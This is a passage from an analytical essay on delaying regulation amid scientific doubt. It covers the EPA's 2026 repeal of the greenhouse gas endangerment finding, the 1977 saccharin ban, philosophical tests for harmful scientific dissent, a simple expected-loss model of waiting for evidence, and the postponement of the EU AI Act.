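By mid-November 2026, coal mines were 19 months past their original compliance date and other mines were seven months past theirs. Multiplying the average by the delay gives about 26 deaths if all mines had been due on the earlier date, and about 10 if all had been due on the later one. The estimate for the actual mix of mines is between the two.

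Neither number is a count of people who have already died. Hardly anyone dies of silica within two years of breathing it, so enforcing the rule on time would have saved almost nobody by 2026. The benefit grows as miners who have worked under the lower limit reach the age when they would otherwise have fallen ill.

For the same reason, the average can understate how many deaths a delay eventually causes. Suppose that the 1,000 avoided deaths all fall within 60 years of compliance, and that the yearly number rises in a straight line from zero. It would then reach about 33 in the final year. If compliance started one year late, the same 60 years would no longer include that final year, when the rule prevents the most deaths. The delay would therefore cause about 33 deaths, twice the simple average, and most of them would occur decades later. The straight line is only an illustration, and the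 total of 1,000 depends on MSHA's estimates of the risk and on how well mines would have complied.

Current deaths can be a misleading measure of how common a disease is. According to CHEST Physician's *Black lung disease mortality on the rise, recent analysis shows*, black lung deaths in the United States fell from 1,002 in 1999 to 305 in 2018. Over the same years, the disease rate among veteran miners in central Appalachia almost tripled. Annual deaths then rose from 370 in 2020 to 462 in 2023.

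## Greenhouse gases: reopening a finding sixteen years later

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its endangerment finding, the formal conclusion of December 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In the silica dispute, the government delayed a rule without questioning that the dust harms miners, but here the EPA questioned the hazard itself, citing a new government report that played down the dangers of warming. In February 2026 the agency repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas limit for vehicles. By then it had dropped the report, and it argued instead that Congress had never given it the power to set such limits.

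### What the agency found in 2009

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the head of the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgment, contributes to "air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted that wording in 1977 to replace "which endangers", and it lets the agency act on a reasonable forecast of harm.

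In 1999, 19 environmental organisations asked the EPA to apply this section to carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases. The agency refused in 2003, saying that the act did not cover climate change and citing "complex and still evolving science" (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The Supreme Court overturned the refusal by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that greenhouse gases fit the act's definition of an air pollutant. The EPA could decline to regulate them only if it determined that they did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. Preferring another policy was not enough, so scientific uncertainty too great for any judgement was now one of the few lawful reasons for not regulating.

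The EPA decided in 2009 that the science was good enough to support a finding on six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane. It considered the gases together and found them to be the largest human cause of climate change. It concluded that warming can raise the risk of illness and death through heat, dirtier air and extreme weather, and can harm farming, forests, water supplies and coasts. Separately, it found that vehicles contribute to the problem, since those on American roads produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005. The agency conceded that it would usually want a larger share before regulating a local pollutant, but argued that climate change has many fairly small contributors and that all of them have to do their part.

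The finding obliged the EPA to set emissions limits, though it set none itself. Standards for cars followed in 2010 and for lorries in 2011. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the agency later used the finding to justify almost all its compulsory greenhouse gas controls, including those on power plants, aircraft, and methane from oil and gas operations.

### The 2012 ruling

Opponents almost immediately asked the EPA to reconsider the finding. Several petitions relied on emails taken from a server at the University of East Anglia, in England, where prominent climate researchers worked. Others pointed to mistakes in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The EPA rejected these petitions in August 2010 and a later group in 2022.

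Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The challengers complained that the agency had relied on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies instead of judging the evidence itself. The judges replied that reading other people's research is how science works, and that an agency need not prove the existence of atoms again whenever it takes up a scientific question. They agreed that the challengers had found two errors in the IPCC's report, about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, but the EPA had relied on neither.

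The challengers also argued that the science was too uncertain to support a finding. The court held that some uncertainty is not enough to invalidate a finding under a law designed to prevent harm. When evidence is hard to obtain because it lies at the frontier of scientific knowledge, the EPA does not have to prove every step from cause to effect. If it had to wait for certainty, it could act only after the harm it was meant to prevent had occurred. The Supreme Court placed a heavier burden on OSHA in the benzene case, requiring the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The Supreme Court later narrowed the EPA's power over greenhouse gases from factories and power plants but left the finding in place.

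### The reopening

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the EPA to advise on the "legality and continuing applicability" of the finding. A month later, the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, recommended reconsidering it. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the final repeal rule, summarises his memorandum. He cited recent Supreme Court decisions that had limited agencies' powers. He also noted that the 2009 finding had acknowledged significant uncertainties, which he said the agency should re-examine in light of newer evidence. Any honest assessment acknowledges uncertainties, so this argument could be used against almost any scientific finding. The EPA announced the reconsideration on 12 March.

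The proposal, which Zeldin signed on 29 July 2025, mainly disputed the EPA's legal authority. The agency now said that the act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. As an alternative, it proposed to find that the science no longer supported the conclusions of 2009, which it considered too pessimistic. Its practical arguments included that no vehicle technology could measurably affect the climate, and that more expensive new cars would keep older, dirtier and less safe ones on the road.

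The EPA relied almost entirely on a Department of Energy report for its alternative scientific case, according to Chemnick (2025) in *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who used to run an oilfield services company, had chosen five authors known for arguing that mainstream scientists overstate the risks of warming: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They called themselves the Climate Working Group. The department released their 141-page report on the day of the proposal, and Wright and Zeldin announced the two documents together in Indianapolis.

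The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that American tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea level rise. They stressed that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They also thought that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that any direct effect of American policy on the global climate would be too small to detect.

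### What other scientists answered

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own assessment in September 2025. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. More than 85 climate scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, separately reviewed the Energy Department's report chapter by chapter. The most useful disagreements are about points where the report's five authors started from something true.

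The working group observed that climate models disagree widely about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, with estimates from 1.8 to 5.7°C, and that many of them overestimate warming. Some of the newest models do. But the IPCC had recognised this problem in 2021 and no longer simply averaged the models. It combined them with temperature records and evidence from ancient climates, and put the likely warming at 2.5 to 4°C. A flaw in some models therefore does little to weaken a conclusion that rests on several kinds of evidence.

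The tide gauges are a different problem because they measure the height of the sea against the land beside them, and on many American coasts the land is sinking or rising. Currents and winds also push the local sea level up and down for years at a time. These changes can easily hide an acceleration in a few gauge records. Satellites have measured almost the whole ocean since 1993, and the global rate of sea level rise has roughly doubled since then.

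Scientists also agree that carbon dioxide helps plants grow. The dispute is over the net effect, because heat, drought and floods can cancel the gain, and extra carbon dioxide lowers the protein content of some crops. The EPA had considered the effect on crops in 2009 and judged that the balance of risk pointed towards harm. The working group was entitled to weigh the evidence differently, but it had not found anything the agency had overlooked.

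### A committee formed unlawfully

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaigning organisations, sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government to balance the views on its outside advisory panels and open their meetings and records to the public. Mine operators used the same act in the 1990s to obstruct the government's study of diesel exhaust.

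The Energy Department argued that the group was exempt from the act because it had only reviewed literature. Judge William Young, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, rejected that argument in September but declined to issue an emergency order because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. Wright disbanded the group that month. In December Young ordered the department to release the group's records. On 30 January 2026 the court declared that the government had broken the act's rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

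The judgment concerned how the department had chosen and run the group. The court did not rule on sea levels or climate models, and an unlawfully formed panel can still reach correct conclusions. But the department had picked five people from one side of a debate, let them work in private, and published their conclusions on the day another agency needed them. The public did not learn that the group existed until its report came out, by which time the EPA had already used an earlier draft.

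### What the final rule kept

The EPA issued the repeal two weeks after the judgment. It wrote that it was not relying on the Energy Department's report "for any aspect of this final action", and mentioned concerns that commenters had raised. It added that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the science of 2009, but that the agency "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies in this regulatory context" because it lacked authority to regulate. It also withdrew its refusals of the 2010 and 2022 petitions against the finding, partly because they had decided scientific questions that it now thought it should not address. The EPA therefore kept its doubts about the finding on record without offering any new analysis that others could test.

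The EPA based the repeal mainly on the reading of the act that limits it to local and regional pollution. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide an issue of great economic and political importance. In its legal argument, the agency returned to some of the language of doubt, describing the causal links between emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted by intervening and confounding factors" to fall under the statute. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit had held that the same section does not require step-by-step proof.

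Finally, the EPA argued that the limits were futile. It calculated that eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from every American vehicle, old and new, would reduce global warming by about 0.037°C and sea level rise by 1.4 centimetres by 2100. Recorded global temperatures varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the calculated temperature reduction. Because the standards cover only new vehicles and do not eliminate their emissions, the agency halved its temperature estimate to about 0.019°C.

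The comparison with yearly variation shows only that the effect would be hard to detect. Temperatures vary from year to year, but the avoided warming would last. The same argument would also excuse nearly every other source of emissions, since few countries or industries could cool the planet noticeably on their own. In 2007 the Supreme Court had called the contribution of American vehicles meaningful "by any standard" and observed that agencies usually reduce large problems gradually. The EPA's objection about cost is more serious, because a few hundredths of a degree might be a poor return if the limits cost trillions of dollars, as the agency claimed. But it expressly declined to base any part of the repeal on its own cost-benefit analysis. Kranz and colleagues point out that the repeal, which the agency presents as a legal decision, still depends on the scientific conclusion that these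 emissions are too small to matter.

### Why the EPA dropped the science

The day after the repeal, Waldman (2026) wrote in *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* that the administration seemed unwilling to risk a court battle over climate science. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* likewise suggests that the EPA probably thought the scientific argument legally vulnerable, given the opposition from scientists and the ruling against the working group. But when Chemnick asked the agency in December 2025 whether it still considered the report credible, it answered that it had always viewed the repeal as "legal in nature".

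The agency's version has some merit. The president asked about legality in his order, and the agency put the legal argument first in its proposal. A legal victory would also last longer than a scientific finding, which a new head of the EPA could reverse. If the courts agree that the act does not cover climate change, no later administration can bring the limits back without Congress. The administration would therefore have had reason to prefer the legal argument even if the report had been excellent.

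But that does not explain why the EPA abandoned the scientific argument. The agency said that its lack of authority made the science unnecessary. Yet it kept futility as an independent reason for repealing the standards, in case judges rejected its reading of the act, and it could have kept the science as another fallback. In 2007 the Supreme Court had expressly allowed scientific uncertainty as a reason and rejected an argument much like the EPA's new legal one. If the EPA had trusted its scientific case, it would have wanted to keep it.

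Time probably mattered too. The EPA had received about 572,000 written comments, with more on the scientific alternative than on any other topic. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush and now represents industry clients, told Chemnick that the EPA could not have answered them all meaningfully on its schedule. The agency also could not easily have replaced the report with better evidence, because it would have had to publish a new proposal and take comments again. By dropping the alternative, the EPA avoided answering those comments and could call the National Academies' assessment irrelevant to the decision.

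No published document shows which of these reasons decided the matter, though the weakness of the scientific case probably helped. The claim that disputed science opened the process needs more qualification. The first draft of the working group's report is dated 27 May 2025, almost eleven weeks after the EPA announced the reconsideration, so the report cannot have prompted it. Zeldin's February memorandum did cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to reopen the finding, but it also made legal arguments that might have been enough on their own.

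### What the affected industries wanted

Fossil-fuel companies had paid for publicity campaigns against climate science in earlier decades, but a cabinet secretary commissioned this report. Its five authors had held their views for years, and nothing suggests that they were insincere. If the report is a case of manufactured uncertainty, it is because the government chose only doubters and presented their work as an official review.

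The Harvard programme, a critic of the repeal, calls it "largely unwanted by industry", but vehicle makers and their suppliers sent the EPA comments on both sides. Manufacturers did gain from the repeal, because they no longer have to measure, report or limit greenhouse gases, even for vehicles they have already built. But a company can want looser limits without wanting the EPA to lose its authority altogether. The programme's lawyers warn that if the agency has no power over these gases, people harmed by climate change may find it easier to sue the companies that emit them, and states may write their own rules. The Zero Emission Transportation Association, an electric-vehicle trade group, challenged the repeal in court two days after its publication.

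Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the repeal did not cover fuel-economy standards, limits on other vehicle pollutants, or greenhouse gas limits for power plants and factories. Nasi and Wussow (2026), in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, expect the administration to use the same legal approach against greenhouse gas rules throughout the economy.

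### The case in court

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published in the Federal Register, and 24 states followed in March. The challenges are before the D.C. Circuit, which in June 2026 upheld the fine-particle limit against the EPA's wishes. Some people who share the agency's view of the act still expect it to lose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), by a lawyer who once drafted a brief arguing that the act does not authorise climate regulation, calls the repeal "a costly, symbolic gesture". He considers the EPA's arguments weak because the Supreme Court decided otherwise in 2007 and rarely revisits its reading of a statute.

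The case has moved slowly, partly at the challengers' request. In April 2026 environmental groups and states asked the EPA to reconsider because, they said, it had relied on modelling the public had no chance to comment on. The environmental groups then asked the court to wait 90 days before calling for a briefing timetable, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. On 22 April the court postponed the timetable until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until a new president can reverse it in 2029. By mid-August the court had still set no dates for the main arguments, a delay criticised in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation.

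For now the delay favours the EPA, because the repeal took effect on 20 April. In May, eighteen young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues, arguing that extra emissions would threaten their lives and burden their religious freedom. The other challengers took no position on the request (Climate Litigation Database, *Venner v. EPA*, 2026). *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a panel of the court refused it on 5 October. The vehicle limits therefore remain repealed while the judges consider whether the EPA had the power to set them.

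## Saccharin: a demand for more proof that was right

People who respond to a safety measure by asking for more proof sometimes turn out to be right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from food because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Industry and the public protested, and Congress suspended the ban. Over the next two decades, researchers found good reasons to think that the rat tumours did not predict cancer in people.

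### Eight hundred drinks a day

The FDA was applying a law that had been in force for 19 years. Under the Delaney clause, which Congress added to the food laws in 1958, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer "when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not let the agency weigh the size of the risk or the benefits of the product, which makes it almost the reverse of the significant-risk test that the Supreme Court later applied to benzene.

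The FDA announced its plan to ban saccharin on 9 March 1977, after a Canadian study of rats. Saccharin had been the only artificial sweetener on the American market since cyclamate was banned in 1969. Dieters, diabetics and makers of diet foods were outraged, as American Heritage's *The FDA Targets Saccharine* (2025) recounts. The Calorie Control Council, a trade association for the low-calorie food and drink industry, ran advertisements against the proposed ban. Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* supported the ban and warned that Congress might gut the law.

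Opponents often pointed out that the rats had eaten a diet of 5% saccharin, which for a person would mean about 800 diet drinks a day. Toxicologists used such high doses because a laboratory can usually afford only about 100 animals for a test. Suppose a chemical at ordinary doses gives cancer to one person in 10,000. A hundred rats on ordinary doses would almost certainly show nothing, yet if all 220 million Americans of the time consumed the chemical, 22,000 would get cancer. Researchers therefore raise the dose until a carcinogen should affect at least one animal in ten, and assume that smaller doses cause the same disease less often.

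Later that year Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label on products containing saccharin. The exception applied only to saccharin, and Congress did not change the Delaney clause. According to Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin*, Congress then extended the suspension several times, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

### What scientists agreed on in 1977

Before acting, Congress asked its research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to review the evidence. OTA's chapter *Saccharin Risks* gives most weight to three independent experiments on two generations of rats. Researchers fed saccharin to the parents and then to their offspring, so the second generation was exposed to it in the womb, through their mothers' milk and in their food for life. All three found more bladder cancer in the second generation, especially among males. Several older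 studies had found no effect, but OTA judged that none was comparable in design and that some were too insensitive to detect one.

The other evidence was weaker. OTA commissioned 12 quick laboratory tests of whether saccharin damages genes. Of the ten completed, three were weakly positive and seven were negative. Studies of people had found no link with bladder cancer, though they could easily have missed one. In a British study of diabetics, who use more saccharin than most people, four died of bladder cancer, when 5.8 deaths were expected. But by the end of the study, only about 23% of the surviving diabetics would have taken saccharin daily for ten years, and cancers can take decades to appear.

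OTA concluded that saccharin was a carcinogen in animals and a "potential cause of cancer in humans". It also found that saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens yet detected in rats. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on peanuts, produced tumours at less than a millionth of the dose. OTA saw no reliable way to estimate how many people saccharin would harm.

Judging by this review, experts agreed strongly that saccharin caused cancer in rats, and fairly strongly that a chemical that causes cancer in animals should be suspected of causing it in people. They agreed on little beyond that, and Food Engineering reports that many scientists and health professionals opposed the ban. There was no consensus that saccharin gives people cancer, so the protesters were not rejecting one.

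### How the rats got their tumours

OTA had listed questions it could not answer, including why male rats were more sensitive than females. Later experiments suggested an answer. The National Toxicology Program, which keeps the official federal list of carcinogens, summarises this answer in its *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition*.

When a rat eats a diet of 3% or more sodium saccharin, it produces more urine, with more sodium in it. If the urine is not acidic enough, crystals or other solid particles form. They damage the bladder lining, cells multiply to repair it, and this prolonged growth can lead to a tumour. Male rats have a lot of protein in their urine, which may partly explain why they were most affected. The bladder lining also grows fastest around weaning, which may explain why the tests that started early in life found cancer and many others did not. Human urine is different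 enough that researchers do not expect this sequence in people, and unlike many carcinogens, saccharin does not bind to DNA.

Even with this evidence, experts took some time to agree. The program had listed saccharin in 1981 as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans. The Calorie Control Council asked it to reconsider under the health department's recently broadened rules, which allowed evidence about how a tumour arises. Two government review groups favoured removal. CancerNetwork's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen* reported that the program's board of scientific counselors rejected their advice in 1997 by four votes to three. The consumer advocate Michael Jacobson, who spoke at the board's meeting, argued in the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that animal studies had also linked saccharin to cancers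 outside the bladder.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer moved saccharin to its "not classifiable" group in 1999, according to OEHHA, California's environmental health office. The National Toxicology Program removed it from the U.S. list of carcinogens in 2000, but wrote that studies could not fully exclude a small extra risk for heavy users. In the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, Kenneth Olden, who ran the institute that issued the list, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step".

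The people who wanted more proof in 1977 were right that the rat studies did not settle the question for humans, but most of them had no good evidence for thinking so. The joke about 800 drinks was partly right, because the bladder damage appears consistently only at very high doses, though nobody had shown that yet. Opponents of a MOCA standard had dismissed animal tests in much the same way in 1973, years before bladder tumours were found in exposed workers. An official who heard both objections at the time could not have told from the argument alone which one was right.

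The saccharin case illustrates why manufactured doubt is hard to recognise while a dispute is still open. Historians usually look for contradictory internal documents, hidden funding and demands for ever stronger proof. These signs concern how a party behaves, and a party can behave badly and still be right. The Calorie Control Council had an obvious commercial interest in its petition, but the review groups found its evidence convincing.

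### When dissent does harm

Some philosophers have looked for a test for harmful dissent that does not depend on knowing the dissenters' motives. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, start with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the main United Nations climate report. Most people sense that something is wrong with this offer, but Biddle and Leuschner find it surprisingly hard to say what. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and a wish for money or fame can lead them to do useful work. Dissent from people who care only about money would probably be harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove such motives, and some climate sceptics are sincere.

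Biddle and Leuschner turn instead to inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to accept that a drug has no dangerous side effects than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A study's design can also shift this risk. Biddle and Leuschner cite research on low doses of bisphenol A, in which 90% of government-funded studies found an association with harm and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although the main worry about bisphenol A is that it acts like oestrogen. Using that strain lowered the chance of a false alarm but greatly raised the chance of missing a real danger.

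On their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms science if four conditions all hold. First, wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences. Second, the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards. Third, the research avoids errors that would hurt producers by accepting errors that would hurt the public. Fourth, the two kinds of error harm largely different people.

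They count damage to knowledge as a harm, along with damage to health. Someone who attacks Einstein's account of simultaneity with bad arguments is only doing bad science, because no industry will use the attack to call physicists before a legislature. Climate scientists have had to answer the same faulty objections repeatedly, and politicians have demanded years of records from some of them. This takes time from their research and may lead other scientists to avoid the subject.

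The hypothesis was that saccharin causes cancer in people. Wrongly rejecting it could have been disastrous, and the industry certainly wanted to avoid an unnecessary ban. But the same people would often have suffered from a mistake in either direction. A diabetic who drank diet soda would bear the cancer risk if saccharin stayed on the market and lose the only artificial sweetener available if it was banned. The later work on rat urine also followed normal laboratory practice. The research that vindicated saccharin therefore passes Biddle and Leuschner's test, which counts in the test's favour.

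The test would have given a less clear result for the argument people were making in 1977. Anyone who dismissed the rat studies because of the high doses was rejecting an established standard of toxicology. The standards then changed when the health department agreed to consider how a tumour arises. If critics must always follow current standards, they will struggle to show that a standard leads to the wrong conclusion about a particular chemical.

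### The objection, and some replies

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have argued against such tests for more than a decade. Their *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) accepts that companies have paid for dissent to stall regulation, but calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. A test can wrongly discredit an honest critic, and others with real doubts may then stay silent. Because science finds its mistakes through criticism, the public could lose more from their silence than it gains from silencing a few paid sceptics.

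*The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) examines Biddle and Leuschner's conditions in detail, and Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) sets out the main points. The conditions miss some of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe, are acting against the interests of drug companies, so they are not protecting producers. Even climate scepticism hurts some producers, such as makers of wind and solar equipment. These cases don't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, but they show that the conditions are of little use to a health ministry dealing with denial of the cause of AIDS.

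A different objection applies to the condition about standards. The two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because one group sees a signal in data where another sees noise. Whoever applies the test must first take a side in the scientific dispute it was supposed to help settle.

In reply, Miller replaces the conditions about producers with broader ones. He counts dissent as inappropriate if it arose from a politically illegitimate process, would spread the risks of error unfairly, or uses a threshold of evidence outside a workable range. Researchers normally treat a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A threshold of 6% would work about as well, but one of 45% would accept results hardly better than chance. He also objects to methods that rule out an unwelcome answer in advance. In one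 experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize had died after eight days. In the next, the researcher, an industry employee, stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe for them.

Fairness is hard to judge when the two sides predict different harms. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS think the drugs cause the symptoms, so to them treating patients is the unfair risk. In such cases Miller would follow the consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it. The researchers should use terms in the same way, a varied group of people should share the view, and the evidence should come from several methods. The last requirement helps with saccharin, because in 1977 the case for human harm rested mainly on one kind of evidence. Rat experiments pointed to cancer, but studies of people found no link and gene tests were mixed. Miller's approach would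 therefore have given officials some reason to listen to the doubters. The evidence that fine particles or silica dust harm people, by contrast, is of several kinds.

Miller's approach still relies a lot on judgement, because he leaves ethicists and politicians to decide which political processes are legitimate and which risks are fair. A company and a campaign group would probably give different answers.

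Others have tried to fix the original test. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps the four conditions but treats each as a matter of degree and weighs them together, so that very strong evidence for some can make up for weak evidence for others. This version would count the denial of HIV's role in AIDS as detrimental. It would also allow the judgment of a piece of dissent to change as the science changes, which suits saccharin well. But two reasonable people can weigh the same factors differently. Le Bihan and Amadi's *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017) shortens the list to skewed science and effective publicity, which is easier to apply but still requires someone to decide what counts as skewed.

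Nash's *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* answers the objection about danger more directly. It argues that leaving bad dissent alone can be dangerous too, so targeting it will sometimes be the best choice available. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientists more trustworthy, so that bad dissent does less damage. That may well be the better policy over decades, but it offers little to an agency that has to decide this year whether to enforce a rule.

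It seems reasonable to use these tests to decide how closely to check research, but unwise to use them to decide who may speak. The seven board members who split over saccharin in 1997 were all taking part in a legitimate review, even though at least three of them were wrong.

### The arithmetic of waiting

An official can often decide whether to enforce a rule without knowing whether the doubt about it is honest. Suppose that a study lasting T years will settle whether a harm is real, and that the government can enforce the rule during the study and drop it afterwards if the harm is not real. Let p be the chance that the harm is real, H the harm that a year of enforcement would prevent if it is, and C the yearly cost of enforcement in the same units.

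After the study, the government will do the right thing whichever course it took earlier. The two courses differ only during the T years. In each of those years, enforcement prevents an expected harm of pH and costs C, so the expected loss from waiting is

T(pH − C).

If H = 100, C = 20 and T = 3, and the harm is 90% likely, waiting loses 3 × (90 − 20) = 210. At 30% it still loses 30, even though the harm probably isn't real. At 10% waiting gains 30. Waiting and acting come out equal when the probability of harm is C/H, here 20%. This illustrates Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles, that the more harmful a missed danger would be compared with the cost of precaution, the less proof it takes to justify acting.

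A longer study increases the gain or loss but does not change which course is better. The need for more research is also not a reason to wait in this simple case, because the research goes ahead either way.

Sunk costs reduce the loss from waiting. A mine that installs ventilation cannot get the money back if the study finds the dust harmless. This one-off cost, K, is not included in C. Companies must spend K if the government enforces the law at once, but if it waits for the study, they spend K only if the harm is real. Waiting therefore saves K with probability 1 − p, so the loss from waiting is T(pH − C) − (1 − p)K.

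Harm that outlasts the exposure, by contrast, counts against waiting. H already includes deaths caused by a year's exposure, even if they occur decades later. But some pollutants stay in soil or water and keep doing damage after a ban, and a delay may let an industry grow until its product is hard to remove. If waiting would lock in extra damage D when the harm is real, the loss from waiting rises by pD. The table uses K = 50 and D = 400 as examples. Positive numbers mean that waiting is the worse choice.

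| Chance the harm is real | Fully reversible | With sunk cost of 50 | With lasting damage of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 210 | 205 | 570 |
| 0.3 | 30 | −5 | 150 |
| 0.1 | −30 | −75 | 10 |

When harm is very likely, adding the sunk cost or the lasting damage doesn't matter much to the decision. The sunk cost changes the decision when the chance of harm is 30%, and the lasting damage changes it when the chance is 10%. A company that points to equipment it could never resell therefore has a sound argument, but only where the evidence of harm is fairly weak.

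The length of the study also matters, because companies pay the sunk cost once while the expected harm builds up every year. At 30%, waiting gains 5 if the study takes the promised three years but loses 5 if it takes four. Studies often run late, and the one on diesel exhaust in mines took 20 years from first plans to results.

Saccharin shows how hard these numbers can be to estimate. OTA cited estimates of up to several thousand new cancers a year, but warned that such figures might be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, and stressed that the true risk might be higher. But several thousand cases was already a large share of all bladder cancer in the country, so for that disease a large error could realistically only have been an overestimate. Suppose that H was 3,000 cases and p was 10%. A ban would then have prevented an expected 300 cancers a year, which is a strong reason to act. If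 the estimate of H was 100 times too high, the ban would have prevented an expected three.

C was no easier to estimate. It included losses to diabetics and dieters as well as to manufacturers, and OTA found that nobody had tested whether artificial sweeteners improve anyone's health. The Delaney clause avoided these calculations by treating any proven animal carcinogen as unacceptable. Its defenders could fairly say that the FDA might never ban anything if it had to wait for a reliable estimate of H.

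It is also doubtful that a government can drop a food additive rule after the study. The FDA banned cyclamate in 1969 and opened new hearings on it in July 1977. If a saccharin ban had lasted until the sweetener came off the federal list in 2000, Americans would have lived under it for 23 years and, as far as anyone can now tell, it would have prevented little or no cancer. This does not prove that a ban would have been the wrong choice in 1977, when p was much higher than it looks today. Congress's warning label was a smaller burden than a ban, since it let people decide for themselves while the research continued.

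## AI laws postponed, replaced or reopened so far

The dispute over saccharin was largely about whether it harmed people, but governments that have retreated from AI rules have mostly given other reasons. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act because technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one after companies called the original unworkable. Only the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited a lack of evidence of harm, when it cancelled an order against a software company in December 2025.

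### The EU waits for its standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include those used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. The makers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into regulated products.

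The act states many of these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no figure for software that screens job applicants. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into tests an engineer could run, and regulators would then presume that a company following the standards complied with the law. The standards came late. According to the law firm CMS, official guidance was also late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

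In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause on the EU's AI Act. They complained that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, which is an argument about feasibility and cost. The Commission at first ruled out a pause, but proposed one in November. Its proposal would have started the duties for high-risk systems some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other aids were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

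Parliament and the member states failed to agree at the end of April 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. They made the Commission's two latest dates fixed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the signature to 8 July. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. It delayed the duties by 16 months for those systems and by a year for systems in products.

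The official reason was feasibility. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, says the purpose is to have standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. The argument has some merit, though the standards are optional. A company could have met the act's requirements in its own way and documented how, but a regulator might later have disagreed, and a small firm without specialist lawyers would have found that risk hard to judge. This is a good reason not to fine companies that made an honest attempt in the first year, but a weaker reason to free all companies from the duty, including those that could already comply.

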